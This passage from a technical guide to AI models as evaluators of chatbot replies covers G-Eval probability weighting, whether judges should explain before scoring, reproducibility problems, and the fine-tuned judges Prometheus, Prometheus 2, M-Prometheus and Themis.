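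In an invented example, someone says that they saw an octopus at the aquarium, and the supplied fact is that octopuses have three hearts. Reply A is "I like the aquarium also. The octopus has three hearts." Reply B is "Lucky you! Apparently they have three hearts." Twenty attempts at scoring each reply for naturalness might come out like this:

| Reply | Ones | Twos | Threes | Commonest score | Weighted score |
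|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 2.15 |
| B | 1 | 11 | 8 | 2 | 2.35 |

Reply A's average score is (3 × 1 + 11 × 2 + 6 × 3) / 20 = 43/20 = 2.15, and reply B's is (1 × 1 + 11 × 2 + 8 × 3) / 20 = 47/20 = 2.35. The most common score is 2 for both, so the replies would tie if the judge reported only that score. Averaging 20 attempts allows 41 possible scores from 1 to 3.

*TrustJudge* (2025) makes the same point formally. Many different distributions have the same most common score, and the average preserves more of the information in them, but not all of it. Twenty scores of 2 have an average of 2, and so do ten scores of 1 and ten of 3, but in the second case the judge is divided between the lowest and the highest mark. The counts are easy to store along with the average, and replies with divided counts are good ones for a person to check.

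Twenty attempts also give only a rough estimate. If the shares in the table were the true probabilities, a new set of 20 attempts per reply would fail to put B ahead of A about 18% of the time. With five attempts per reply it would fail about 40% of the time, and with 100 about 1%. This noise affects a correlation over hundreds of replies much less, and Chiang and Lee report that results were quite robust with five or more attempts. Five may therefore be enough to measure a judge's agreement with people, but choosing between two similar replies takes many more attempts.

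If a provider does return probabilities, one request replaces the 20 attempts. The probabilities usually arrive as logarithms, which the developer has to convert back. Some of the probability goes to tokens that are not scores, such as a word that would begin a sentence. Suppose 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 0.10, 0.52 and 0.28, and other tokens share the remaining 0.10. The formula then gives 1.98, which is too low. Dividing by 0.90, the total probability of the three scores, corrects it to 2.20. On scales that go up to 10, a first token of 1 may be the beginning of 10, because some models write numbers one digit at a time.

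For groundedness, which is scored 0 or 1, the weighted score is the probability of a 1. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) scores yes-or-no verdicts with the same formula as UniEval. The paper leaves sampled verdicts out of its main comparison because they contain many ties and lose most of the information about ranking.

On news summaries, weighting helped GPT-3.5 more than GPT-4. In the conference version of their paper, Liu and colleagues report that weighting raised rank correlation with human ratings by 0.03 to 0.09 for GPT-3.5, depending on the criterion, and by 0.001 to 0.036 for GPT-4. Unlike GPT-4, GPT-3.5 supplied its probabilities, so more exact weights may account for some of the difference. GPT-4's average Kendall correlation, however, fell from 0.446 to 0.418 with weighting. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the many ties among whole-number scores, which can inflate Kendall correlation.

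Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested weighting more widely, using four judges, including GPT-4o and Prometheus 2, on pairs of chatbot answers where one was known to be better. The weighted average identified the better answer more accurately than the most probable verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons.

Their results also show how much information can be lost when scores tie. On the RewardBench benchmark, the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9. GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and those of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, tied on 35%. On those tied pairs, the weighted average was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Extending the scale to 99 did not reduce GPT-4o's ties, which occurred on 20% of the pairs. The test measured general preference between answers, so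 it does not show how much weighting helps when judging naturalness or coherence, although the ties there have the same cause.

Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that weighting usually beats taking a single score, but the best range of scores varied by judge and dataset. A sensible default is the scale the human raters used, because its description of each score still applies.

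### A bare score or an explanation

G-Eval's form allows only a number. To find out whether this restriction helps, Chiang and Lee kept the rest of the prompt and changed its ending. They used ChatGPT (the 2023 model GPT-3.5 Turbo), collected 20 answers for every reply and averaged the ratings. They compared four endings:

- Score only is G-Eval's form.
- Free text asks a question, such as how natural the reply is on a scale of 1 to 3, and does not restrict the answer.
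- Rate-explain asks for the rating first and then the reasons for it.
- Analyze-rate asks for a short analysis first and then the rating.

They also ran the score-only prompt with and without evaluation steps. These are the pooled Pearson correlations that they report for Topical-Chat:

| Ending | Evaluation steps | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
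| Score only (G-Eval) | Yes | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Score only | No | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Free text | No | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Rate-explain | No | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Analyze-rate | No | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Switching from G-Eval's format to analyze-rate raised agreement with human ratings from 0.39 to 0.57 for naturalness and from 0.31 to 0.73 for groundedness, but hardly changed it for coherence. Chiang and Lee advise always asking ChatGPT to explain or analyze when it rates.

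The last row of the table is doubtful, though. Chiang and Lee also published within-context correlations for the same prompts. The analyze-rate row has the same four Pearson values, to three decimals, in both tables, while all the other ChatGPT rows differ. Two different calculations are very unlikely to give identical values, so the pooled row is probably a copy of the within-context one. If so, the right baseline for groundedness is G-Eval's within-context correlation of 0.69, and the gain is 0.04 rather than 0.41.

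Within contexts, the gain is clearer on naturalness, where G-Eval's format reached 0.45 and the two formats with explanations reached 0.57 and 0.62. On groundedness, G-Eval's format reached 0.69 and the other two reached 0.73 and 0.77. The large improvement in groundedness appears only when all the replies are pooled, where even rate-explain, whose row is not a copy, rose to 0.58. Asking for an explanation seems mainly to have made scores comparable across conversations, which is necessary for flagging ungrounded replies.

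With free text, ChatGPT still mostly answered with a bare number, as it did under score only, yet its agreement with people rose on all four criteria. Chiang and Lee conclude that what a model is allowed to write matters more than what it writes. But the free-text ending removes the restriction and also repeats the criterion as a question just before the answer, with a reminder of which end of the scale is low. The repeated question could explain some of the gain.

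Rate-explain is also puzzling because the model writes the rating before the explanation, so only the request for an explanation can affect the rating. Chiang and Lee suggest that ratings close to people's are easier to explain, which makes them more probable when an explanation has to follow. If the request alone has this effect, a developer could stop the output after the rating and avoid paying for the explanation.

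The evaluation steps contributed little. When ChatGPT gave only a score, they made no significant difference for naturalness, coherence or engagingness, and they lowered the pooled correlation for groundedness from 0.36 to 0.31. Within contexts, the Pearson correlation for groundedness was slightly higher with the steps (0.69) than without (0.67), so it is unclear whether they do harm. When ChatGPT also had to explain its ratings, the steps raised the pooled correlations for the other three criteria by 0.03 to 0.05.

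On news summaries, the steps helped ChatGPT more, raising its correlation for coherence from 0.34 to 0.45, although its correlation for fluency fell from 0.36 to 0.32. For GPT-4, Liu and colleagues found that the steps raised the correlations by only 0.01 to 0.02 per criterion. Removing what their table calls the description, apparently the definition of the criterion, lowered GPT-4's correlations by 0.06 to 0.09. A developer's time is therefore better spent on the wording of the criterion than on the steps.

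Bare scores were also more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. When Chiang and Lee added an opening telling ChatGPT to act as a professional human evaluator, G-Eval's correlation for summary coherence fell from 0.45 to 0.31, while analyze-rate's fell only from 0.64 to 0.59. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 reduced the original correlations to 0.36 for G-Eval and 0.59 for analyze-rate. The altered runs used five attempts per summary instead of 20, so part of each drop may come from having fewer attempts. Still, a low temperature should reduce the correlation for bare scores somewhat, because more attempts give the most common digit and ties return.

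### When explaining first makes a judge worse

Wang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about explanations. They had each judge either write a brief explanation before its score or give the score immediately. When the judges scored answers and the researchers took the weighted average, skipping the explanation was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. The effect was largest for small models. With each answer scored separately on RewardBench, accuracy changed as follows:

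| Judge | Explanation first | Score immediately |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 64.6% | 75.2% |

This is probably because an explanation narrows the distribution of scores. On a scale converted to 0–1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution on RewardBench was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Once a model has written that a reply is stiff, it gives almost all the probability to a low score. The weighted average is then close to the most probable score, so the benefit of weighting disappears.

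The two studies used explanations differently, which may account for much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues had the judge write one explanation, always taking the most probable token, and then read the probabilities of the scores that could follow. Chiang and Lee collected 20 answers, each with its own explanation, and averaged the scores. If e is an explanation, the overall probability of a score is

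p(s) = Σ p(e) × p(s | e)

where the sum runs over every explanation the model could write, and p(s | e) is the probability of the score after that explanation. A single explanation provides only one of these terms. Twenty different explanations give an estimate of the whole sum, including the cases where the model could have argued for either a 2 or a 3.

The models and tasks also differed. Wang and colleagues found that explanations did help the smaller models choose the better of two answers without scoring them. On the benchmark MT-Bench, Prometheus 2 chose correctly 75.4% of the time with an explanation and 33.4% without one. For a small judge that scores single replies, it therefore makes sense to start with an immediate score and probability weighting. If the provider hides the probabilities, it is better to start by averaging several ratings, each given with an explanation.

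### Reproducing the published results

Developers who build G-Eval will find it difficult to check their version against the published figures for dialogue. Liu and colleagues released their prompts for news summaries, but for Topical-Chat they published only the engagingness prompt, in their appendix. Chiang and Lee had to write the others from the instructions to the human raters, and theirs may differ from the originals. When the two papers' results for Topical-Chat disagree, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the prompt.

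The released prompt for judging the fluency of summaries asked for a score from 1 to 3, although the human raters had used a scale of 1 to 5. It also defined fluency differently from the raters' instructions, so Chiang and Lee replaced it. They also found that the GPT-4 answers released for fluency came from a prompt without evaluation steps, while those for the other three criteria came from prompts that had them.

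More seriously, Chiang and Lee got quite different correlations from the published ones when they ran the official G-Eval code on the released data. GPT-4's answers were already saved there, so they only had to calculate the correlations.

The conference version corrected some of this. Liu and colleagues changed the Kendall correlation for fluency from 0.378 in the preprint to 0.455, close to the 0.457 that Chiang and Lee had calculated. But the average rank correlation for summaries, the main figure in the abstract, stayed at 0.514, although the four figures it is based on average 0.536. The caption of the Topical-Chat table still does not match its column headings.

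These errors make the published numbers a poor target, but they don't mean that the method fails, since Chiang and Lee's own version of G-Eval also agreed moderately with people. It is safer to run every candidate prompt on the same human ratings and calculate all the correlations with the same code. The Topical-Chat ratings are public in UniEval's code repository.

### Running G-Eval on current models

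GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities in 2023, so G-Eval estimated them by running each prompt 20 times. Several of the strongest commercial models now do not provide them either. Many of these are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the settings for token probabilities and temperature unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the "none" option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Among these models, weighting by token probabilities therefore requires one of the less capable ones, with its reasoning turned off.

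A model that offers probabilities may not return enough of them for G-Eval. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, users tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All four returned the probability of the token they had written, but when one user asked for two or more of the most probable tokens, every model except GPT-5.1 produced a server error. G-Eval needs the probabilities of the other scores too, because the probability of a 2 does not show how the remainder is divided between 1 and 3. A later post reports that GPT-5.4 could return 20 tokens, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

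Google has removed the feature from some of its models. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, asked on Google's developer forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended.

The usual substitute is still to repeat the request and count how often each score appears. In *G-Eval, Explained*, Bhayani recommends this and says it recovers most of the benefit. But developers now have less control over how much the scores vary. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature other than the default, so a developer can send the same prompt 20 times but cannot raise the temperature if all 20 answers are the same.

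Repeated requests are also more expensive with a reasoning model. Scoring 360 replies on four criteria with 20 attempts each takes 28,800 ratings. Each rating in G-Eval's form is only about one token of output, but Claude Opus 5 reasons by default, and Anthropic charges for the reasoning as output even when it does not return the text. To spend less, developers can turn the reasoning off at all but the two highest effort levels, or reduce the attempts from 20 to five, for a total of 7,200 ratings.

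If the judge still reasons before scoring, averaging repeated attempts has an advantage over using token probabilities. The probabilities from a single attempt reflect only one piece of reasoning, and the results from Wang and colleagues suggest that they would be narrow. Each new attempt produces new reasoning, so the average covers more of the ways the model could have judged the reply.

Many developers use G-Eval through a software library, and the libraries do not all calculate the score in the same way:

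- Opik, from the company Comet, follows Liu and colleagues in taking a weighted average, which it computes from the 20 most probable tokens. Its judge scores from 0 to 10, and Opik divides the result by 10. The default judge is GPT-5 nano.
- Kiln has a G-Eval mode, credited to Liu and colleagues, that weights the scores by probability. It also has a mode called "LLM as Judge" that takes the score as written.
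- DeepEval, from Confident AI, returns a score from 0 to 1 together with a reason.

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists weighting as an optional step when probabilities are available. Two teams that both report G-Eval scores may therefore have used different methods. According to Opik's documentation, scores can vary when a developer switches models, because some models do not supply probabilities. In the octopus example, such a switch could turn 2.15 and 2.35 back into two scores of 2. If the developer had set a threshold of 2.2 for acceptable replies, reply B would then fail, although neither the reply nor the prompt had changed.

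Reasoning effort can also differ without anyone choosing it. According to Comet's reference pages, Opik uses the provider's default effort unless developers set it, and that default is typically medium for OpenAI's reasoning models. The main runs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also used default effort, which was medium for the OpenAI and Google judges, high on DeepSeek's own service, and undocumented on OpenRouter, which resells access to models. Differences between two judges at their default settings may therefore partly reflect different levels of effort.

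A developer who runs an open model on their own machine can fix all these settings and read the probability of every token. *Auditing the Judge* notes that one commercial service returns probabilities for at most 20 tokens, which is usually enough for a scale of 1 to 5 but not for one of 1 to 99. Open models also gain a lot from weighting. In the RewardBench test by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B was right 69.6% of the time when it explained its scores first and the researchers took the most probable score. When it scored immediately and they weighted the possible scores by probability, it was right 79.3% of the time, which closed about half the gap to GPT-4o's 88.0% without further training.

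## Building a fine-tuned judge: Prometheus

Weighting scores by probability improves an open model without further training. With Prometheus, Kim and colleagues tried to improve a small open model further by training it on the Feedback Collection, a set of 100,000 examples of scoring. They collected no human ratings for this. GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the examples, and its instructions explain much of what Prometheus does well and badly.

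### How GPT-4 wrote the training data

The researchers built the Feedback Collection in four steps:

1. They wrote 50 rubrics by hand, each with a criterion and a description of every score from 1 to 5.
2. They gave GPT-4 four of these at random and asked for a new one, then had it paraphrase the result. After ten rounds they had 1,000 rubrics.
3. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions that a user might give a chatbot, each with a reference answer worth a 5.
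4. For each of the 20,000 instructions, GPT-4 wrote five responses, one for each score, and feedback explaining each score.

When the researchers asked for everything at once, the responses for different scores were too similar. They got better results by first requesting the instruction and reference answer together, and then each response with its feedback.

The scores in the Feedback Collection are therefore targets, set before the responses were written. GPT-4 was told to write a response worth a 2, for example, and the item kept that score without anyone checking whether the response deserved it. On Feedback Bench, a test set that the researchers made in the same way, GPT-4's ordinary ratings of the responses had a Pearson correlation of only 0.74 with the targets. Prometheus reached 0.86, but it had trained on 100,000 targets of the same kind.

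The training data has 20,000 responses for each score, because a judge trained mostly on high scores may learn to give high scores to everything. FLASK, an existing set of chatbot responses scored on 12 skills such as logical correctness and conciseness, had so many 5s that the researchers had to cut it from 67,500 responses to 30,000 to balance it for a comparison model.

The researchers also kept the responses about the same length at every score, because training would strengthen the usual bias towards long answers if responses worth a 5 were longer than those worth a 1. They told GPT-4 how many sentences the reference answer had and asked for the same number in each response. Most responses have about 200 tokens, whatever their score. Matching the lengths could lower the judge's agreement with people on Topical-Chat, where people tend to rate longer replies as more engaging.

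Unless the rubric was about brevity, the prompts also asked for reference answers that were as detailed as possible, with several paragraphs, a list or step-by-step reasoning, whereas a good reply in casual conversation is often one sentence.

Kim and colleagues trained the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat (7 and 13 billion parameters) to write the feedback and then the score, separated by a fixed marker. Without this training, Llama-2-Chat often gave its score in a form that a program could not read, so a reliable format is one benefit of the training.

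### An example for coherence

Prometheus has no separate field for a conversation, so the conversation goes into the instruction. In this invented example, the judge scores a reply for coherence. The task description is shorter than the real one:

> Task description: Using only the rubric, write detailed feedback on the response. Then give a whole-number score from 1 to 5.
>
> Instruction: Write the next reply in this conversation. The other speaker has just said they took their nephew to the aquarium and he refused to leave the octopus.
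>
> Response to evaluate: Aquariums can be expensive. Have you seen any good films lately?
>
> Reference answer (score 5): I don't blame him! Did it change colour while you were there?
>
> Rubric: Is the response a valid continuation of the conversation?
>
> - Score 1: It has nothing to do with the conversation.
> - Score 2: It is on a related topic but does not react to what the speaker said.
> - Score 3: It reacts to what the speaker said, but only in a generic way.
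> - Score 4: It reacts to what the speaker said, with a small lapse.
> - Score 5: It follows naturally from what the speaker said.

The output might be:

> Feedback: The response mentions aquariums but does not react to the nephew or the octopus, and it then changes the subject to films. So the overall score is 2.
>
> Result: 2

The Topical-Chat raters used shorter scales than Prometheus does, so a developer has to write extra score descriptions, two for coherence and three for groundedness. Scores on scales of different lengths can still be correlated, but the human raters' scales don't define the extra levels.

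The example in PrometheusEval's *Quick Start* scores a response for empathy. Someone describes their loneliness after a break-up and asks for advice. The reference answer is about 300 words long, and the response to be scored gives almost the same advice in the same order: accept your feelings, write in a journal or have some tea, see friends or a therapist, and take your time.

Such similarity is probably common in the training data, because GPT-4 had the reference answer in its prompt whenever it wrote a response. Even the top-scoring responses may differ from their references more in wording than in approach. Asking what happened may be a better reply to the break-up, but the training data probably contains few replies like it.

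### Agreement with people and with GPT-4

The best-known result for Prometheus comes from 45 items, each with its own rubric. Kim and colleagues drew them from Feedback Bench and two sets of chatbot questions, Vicuna Bench and MT Bench, leaving out mathematics and coding. Nine annotators scored the responses. Prometheus 13B had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with their scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 95% interval for 0.897 is 0.82 to 0.94, so 45 items are too few to show whether Prometheus or GPT-4 agrees better with the annotators, though both clearly agree with them better than GPT-3.5 Turbo does.

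The correlation of 0.897 is weak evidence that Prometheus would agree with people about conversation. The annotators and Prometheus had the same reference answer, so both could score a response by comparing it with that text. People who rate open chat have no such reference. The Feedback Bench responses also range from very bad to very good by design, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Finally, the items were answers to instructions, not turns in a casual conversation.

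Agreement was much lower in a larger test. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) compared the original judge's scores with human scores on 2,000 FLASK responses. Even with reference answers, the correlation was 0.449 for the 13B model and 0.348 for the 7B model.

The first paper also measured agreement with GPT-4's scores, shown in this table as Pearson correlations. The Feedback Bench column uses the target scores and rubrics that were not in the training data. The other columns use scores that GPT-4 gave in the ordinary way. The last row shows how well GPT-4's scores agreed when it scored the same responses again.

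| Judge | Feedback Bench | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 13B, untrained | 0.45 | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Training clearly helped, but outside Feedback Bench, Prometheus was still far behind GPT-4. Kim and colleagues suspect the instructions in the other benchmarks differed too much from those in the Feedback Collection. The Feedback Collection has long, detailed instructions, such as a city planner's request for new ways to reduce traffic and pollution, while the other benchmarks have short questions. Messages in casual chat are often even shorter.

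A version of Llama-2-Chat trained on FLASK's 12 criteria scored higher than Prometheus on FLASK, at 0.52. The researchers conclude that training on data from the target task may work best. For a dialogue judge, that would mean training on dialogues.

Annotators also compared the written feedback and preferred Prometheus's to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time. They rejected GPT-4's feedback mainly for being too general and Prometheus's mainly for being too critical. If a judge is equally harsh to every reply, its scores can still correlate highly with people's scores, but too many replies will fall below a fixed threshold.

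Preferred feedback can also be wrong. In one conversation from the paper, a man faces a pole just after sunrise and the pole's shadow falls to his right, so he must be facing south. The chatbot answered east. GPT-4 gave the correct direction in its feedback and scored the answer 3, while Prometheus gave west and scored it 1. The annotators still marked GPT-4's feedback as too abstract.

### What the reference answer contributes

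To find out which parts of the design mattered, Kim and colleagues removed them one at a time from the 7B model. They call this a training ablation, so they apparently trained each version afresh. They also tried other base models. The correlations are with the target scores on Feedback Bench and with GPT-4's scores on Vicuna Bench:

| Version of Prometheus 7B | Feedback Bench, rubrics from training | Feedback Bench, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
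|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| No rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| No written feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| No reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |
| Base model Llama-2 | 0.839 | 0.818 | 0.404 |
| Base model Vicuna-v1.5 | 0.860 | 0.829 | 0.430 |
| Base model Code-Llama | 0.823 | 0.761 | 0.470 |

Removing the reference answer lowered the correlation most in every column. It fell from 0.847 to 0.626 with new rubrics and from 0.457 to 0.349 on Vicuna Bench, about a quarter in each case. On Vicuna Bench, removing the rubric lowered it almost as much. If the researchers did retrain each version, the loss has another cause besides testing the judge without an input it was trained with.

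They explain it by dividing a judge's work into three parts: knowing what matters in the response, estimating what a good answer would be, and comparing the response with that estimate. The rubric supplies the first and the reference answer supplies the second, so the judge only has to make the comparison.

This explanation fits a physics question better than small talk. Even a small model can usually produce a sensible reply to someone whose nephew loved an octopus, so a reference answer helps it little. The reference can also do harm if the judge marks down a good reply for taking a different direction. Groundedness is an exception among the dialogue criteria, but a developer can put the supplied fact in the instruction without writing a complete reference answer.

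The ablation may also exaggerate the loss. GPT-4 had the reference answer when it wrote the Feedback Bench responses, and in one of the paper's examples, its feedback on a chatbot's response compares that response with the reference. A judge without a reference answer therefore lacks information that influenced the scores it has to match. The ablation did not test whether such a judge would also agree less with people who had no reference answer.

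Kim and colleagues advise users to prepare reference answers despite the extra cost. They had GPT-4 write the ones for Vicuna Bench and MT Bench. This can be affordable when several chatbots reply to the same conversations. Topical-Chat, for example, would need 60 reference answers for its 360 replies. But a judge that monitors a chatbot in use needs a new reference answer for every reply, and paying a stronger model to write them uses up much of the money saved by not having that model judge the replies directly.

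### Prometheus 2: combining scoring and ranking

The original Prometheus could only score one response at a time. For Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues added the Preference Collection, 200,000 examples of choosing the better of two responses. They built it from the Feedback Collection, where each instruction has five responses and therefore ten possible pairs. The response with the higher target score counts as better, and GPT-4 wrote feedback on what the two had in common and how they differed. The Preference Collection contains no new judgments of quality, so if a response meant to earn a 4 is really worse than one meant to earn a 3, the pair is mislabeled.

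The obvious way to teach a model both tasks is to train it on both datasets together. That worked poorly for scoring. The researchers instead trained two copies of the same base model, one on scoring and one on ranking, and combined their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In its simplest form, the calculation for each weight is

merged weight = α × scoring weight + (1 − α) × ranking weight

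With α = 0.5, this is the average of the two. The researchers chose a variant called DARE, which randomly drops some of the changes that training made to each copy and enlarges the rest to compensate. For the 7B model, DARE was only slightly better than the simple average, with mean correlations over four scoring benchmarks of 0.660 and 0.652 respectively.

The results below are for the 7B model, which uses Mistral-7B-Instruct as its base. They are mean correlations with GPT-4's scores on Vicuna Bench, MT Bench and FLASK:

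| Training | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.417 |
| Scoring only | 0.539 |
| Scoring and ranking together | 0.485 |
| Two scoring models, merged | 0.517 |
| Scoring and ranking models, merged | 0.624 |

The last figure is probably a little too high because it includes a FLASK correlation of 0.659. The paper's main table gives that result for the larger model and 0.617 for the 7B model. Using 0.617 lowers the mean to 0.610, still well ahead of the others. Merging two scoring models did not help, so the improvement seems to come from learning to rank. Kim and colleagues do not have a full explanation, but they suggest that the two tasks are similar enough to combine, yet differ enough to interfere with each other when one model learns both at once.

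On the 2,000 FLASK responses with human scores, the 7B model's scores had a correlation of 0.545 with the human scores. The larger model, which uses Mixtral-8x7B as its base, reached 0.555, close to Claude 3 Opus at 0.573 but well below GPT-4 at 0.679. All of these judges had a reference answer, and FLASK tests skills such as logic and background knowledge, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the judges rate naturalness or engagingness in chat.

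Prometheus 2 scores only from 1 to 5 or chooses between two responses, so a developer who wants a ten-point scale or a checklist cannot expect it to work as well. Its scores also vary between attempts. When the researchers scored FLASK three times, the agreement between attempts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect), was 0.60 for the 7B model and 0.84 for GPT-4. Averaging several attempts should be particularly useful.

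### Running Prometheus 2 without a reference answer

The official instructions differ on whether a reference answer is required. The model card, prometheus-eval's *prometheus-7b-v2.0*, lists it as one of four required inputs. PrometheusEval's *API Reference* describes it as optional in the software, where the default prompt template omits it. A developer who wants to use reference answers has to select the other template, as in the break-up example.

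Kim and colleagues measured what leaving it out costs. They used the human scores on FLASK and 2,840 human scores on BiGGen Bench, where every item has its own criterion. The correlations with people were:

| Judge | FLASK, with reference | FLASK, without | BiGGen Bench, with reference | BiGGen Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 0.374 | 0.331 | 0.310 | 0.305 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.545 | 0.425 | 0.455 | 0.403 |
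| Mixtral-8x7B, untrained | 0.386 | 0.377 | 0.322 | 0.320 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.555 | 0.411 | 0.472 | 0.424 |
| GPT-4 | 0.679 | 0.616 | 0.599 | 0.554 |

Prometheus 2 works without a reference answer, and the 7B model agrees with people better without one than untrained Mistral does with one. But on FLASK, its agreement with people falls by 0.120 when the reference is removed, nearly three times as much as Mistral's and twice as much as GPT-4's. The researchers take this as a sign that training with reference answers makes a judge depend on them.

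The problem is clearest in the larger model. Training raised its correlation on FLASK by 0.169 over untrained Mixtral when a reference answer was provided, but by only 0.034 without one. Without a reference answer, it also did worse than the smaller model. On BiGGen Bench, training still raised the correlation by 0.104 without a reference answer, so how much of the gain is lost depends heavily on the task. Neither benchmark consists of casual conversation, so developers should compare Prometheus 2 with its untrained base model on their own dialogues before choosing it.

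Ranking may be a better use of Prometheus 2 when there are no reference answers. In three tests without them, Prometheus 2 7B agreed with human preferences more often than Mistral without the judge training. On MT Bench, which has multi-turn conversations, it agreed with people on 70.8% of pairs, excluding ties, compared with 63.8% for Mistral. The training made almost no difference to the larger model there, which agreed on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.4% for Mixtral without it.

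Companies should also check the licence. According to the model card, Prometheus 2 is released under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, but the model and its training data are also subject to OpenAI's terms for generated data. Kim and colleagues state in the paper that the model is suitable for commercial use and that the Preference Collection is for research.

### M-Prometheus and other successors

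Prometheus 2 was trained only on English data. Other researchers made an early multilingual judge, Hercule, by training on translations of the Feedback Collection into six languages. Hercule can score responses but not rank them, and it takes reference answers only in English.

In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) kept the English data from Prometheus 2 and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write new examples directly in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, with 10,000 for scoring and 10,000 for ranking in each language. They also added 80,000 scored translations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The rubrics and feedback remain in English.

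M-Prometheus also changed how the family uses reference answers, by training the judge to work with or without them. Claude wrote them for only half of the new instructions, and the researchers removed half of those for the translations. All of the older English examples have reference answers, so more than half of the complete training data still includes them. The paper's ablations vary the base model, the size and the kinds of data, but not the share of examples with reference answers, so it is unclear how much this change reduced the drop in performance that Prometheus 2 showed without them.

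The results compare M-Prometheus with its own untrained base models. MM-Eval has judges pick the better of two answers, as RewardBench does in English, but covers up to 18 languages. The last column is the Kendall correlation with human rankings of literary translations, which the judges scored without a reference answer:

| Judge | RewardBench | MM-Eval | Literary translation |
|---|---|---|---|
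| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.721 | 0.609 | 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 0.782 | 0.661 | 0.177 |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 0.768 | 0.697 | 0.435 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 0.824 | 0.682 | 0.311 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 0.797 | 0.773 | 0.479 |
| GPT-4o | 0.860 | 0.719 | 0.394 |

Without a reference answer, M-Prometheus 14B scored translations better than GPT-4o did, so a small fine-tuned judge does not always need a reference. But it had trained on scored translations, which fits the finding from FLASK that data from the target task helps most. In an ablation on the 7B model, adding only the translation data raised the correlation from 0.284 to 0.422.

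On the English benchmark RewardBench, the 7B and 14B versions of M-Prometheus were slightly less accurate than the models they were fine-tuned from. On the multilingual benchmarks, Pombal and colleagues found that M-Prometheus was particularly strong on safety and linguistic questions, but the original models were better on chat. For judging chat, a recent open model with a good prompt may therefore work better than one fine-tuned this way.

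The base model also mattered more than most changes to the data. When Pombal and colleagues trained several base models on the English data from Prometheus 2, switching from Mistral to Qwen2.5 raised accuracy on a translated version of RewardBench from 64.5% to 78.2%. Translating that data into three languages lowered accuracy on MM-Eval from 64.6% to 62.8%, while data written directly in the same languages raised it slightly.

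Reference answers are often unavailable. *BoRP* (2026), a paper on large-scale evaluation, uses M-Prometheus 14B as a baseline on a company's internal Chinese data, which has no reference answers. For consistency, the researchers also omitted them on the public HelpSteer2 dataset. The judge scored 6,200 sessions an hour on one A100 graphics processor. Comparisons of published results for the Prometheus family should account for whether the judge had a reference answer.

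## Training a judge that needs no reference answer: Themis and Soda-Eval

A year before M-Prometheus, two research groups trained judges without any reference answers. In *Themis*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe an 8-billion-parameter judge of the same name that scores nine kinds of text, including dialogue. They trained it on GPT-4's evaluations, which they checked against human ratings. In *SODA-EVAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) worked only on dialogue and trained several small models on GPT-4's labels alone.

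### Building Themis

Hu and colleagues started from 58 existing sets of human ratings. Seventeen cover dialogue, with about 91,000 rated items on 17 criteria, and the rest cover tasks such as summarizing, translating and writing stories. Many sets named a criterion without defining it, so the researchers wrote the missing definitions. They left out reference answers because many sets had none, or only poor ones constructed by a program.

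GPT-4 then evaluated each item ten times at a temperature of 1, writing a short analysis and then a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers used three filters to choose the training data:

1. **Self-consistency.** The most common of the ten ratings is the consistent rating. The researchers preferred items on which GPT-4 gave it often, and kept only the evaluations that ended in it.
2. **Closeness to the human rating.** They preferred items whose consistent rating was close to the human one, after converting both to the same scale.
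3. **Inspection.** GPT-4 reread the evaluations and judged whether each analysis kept to the criterion and matched its rating.

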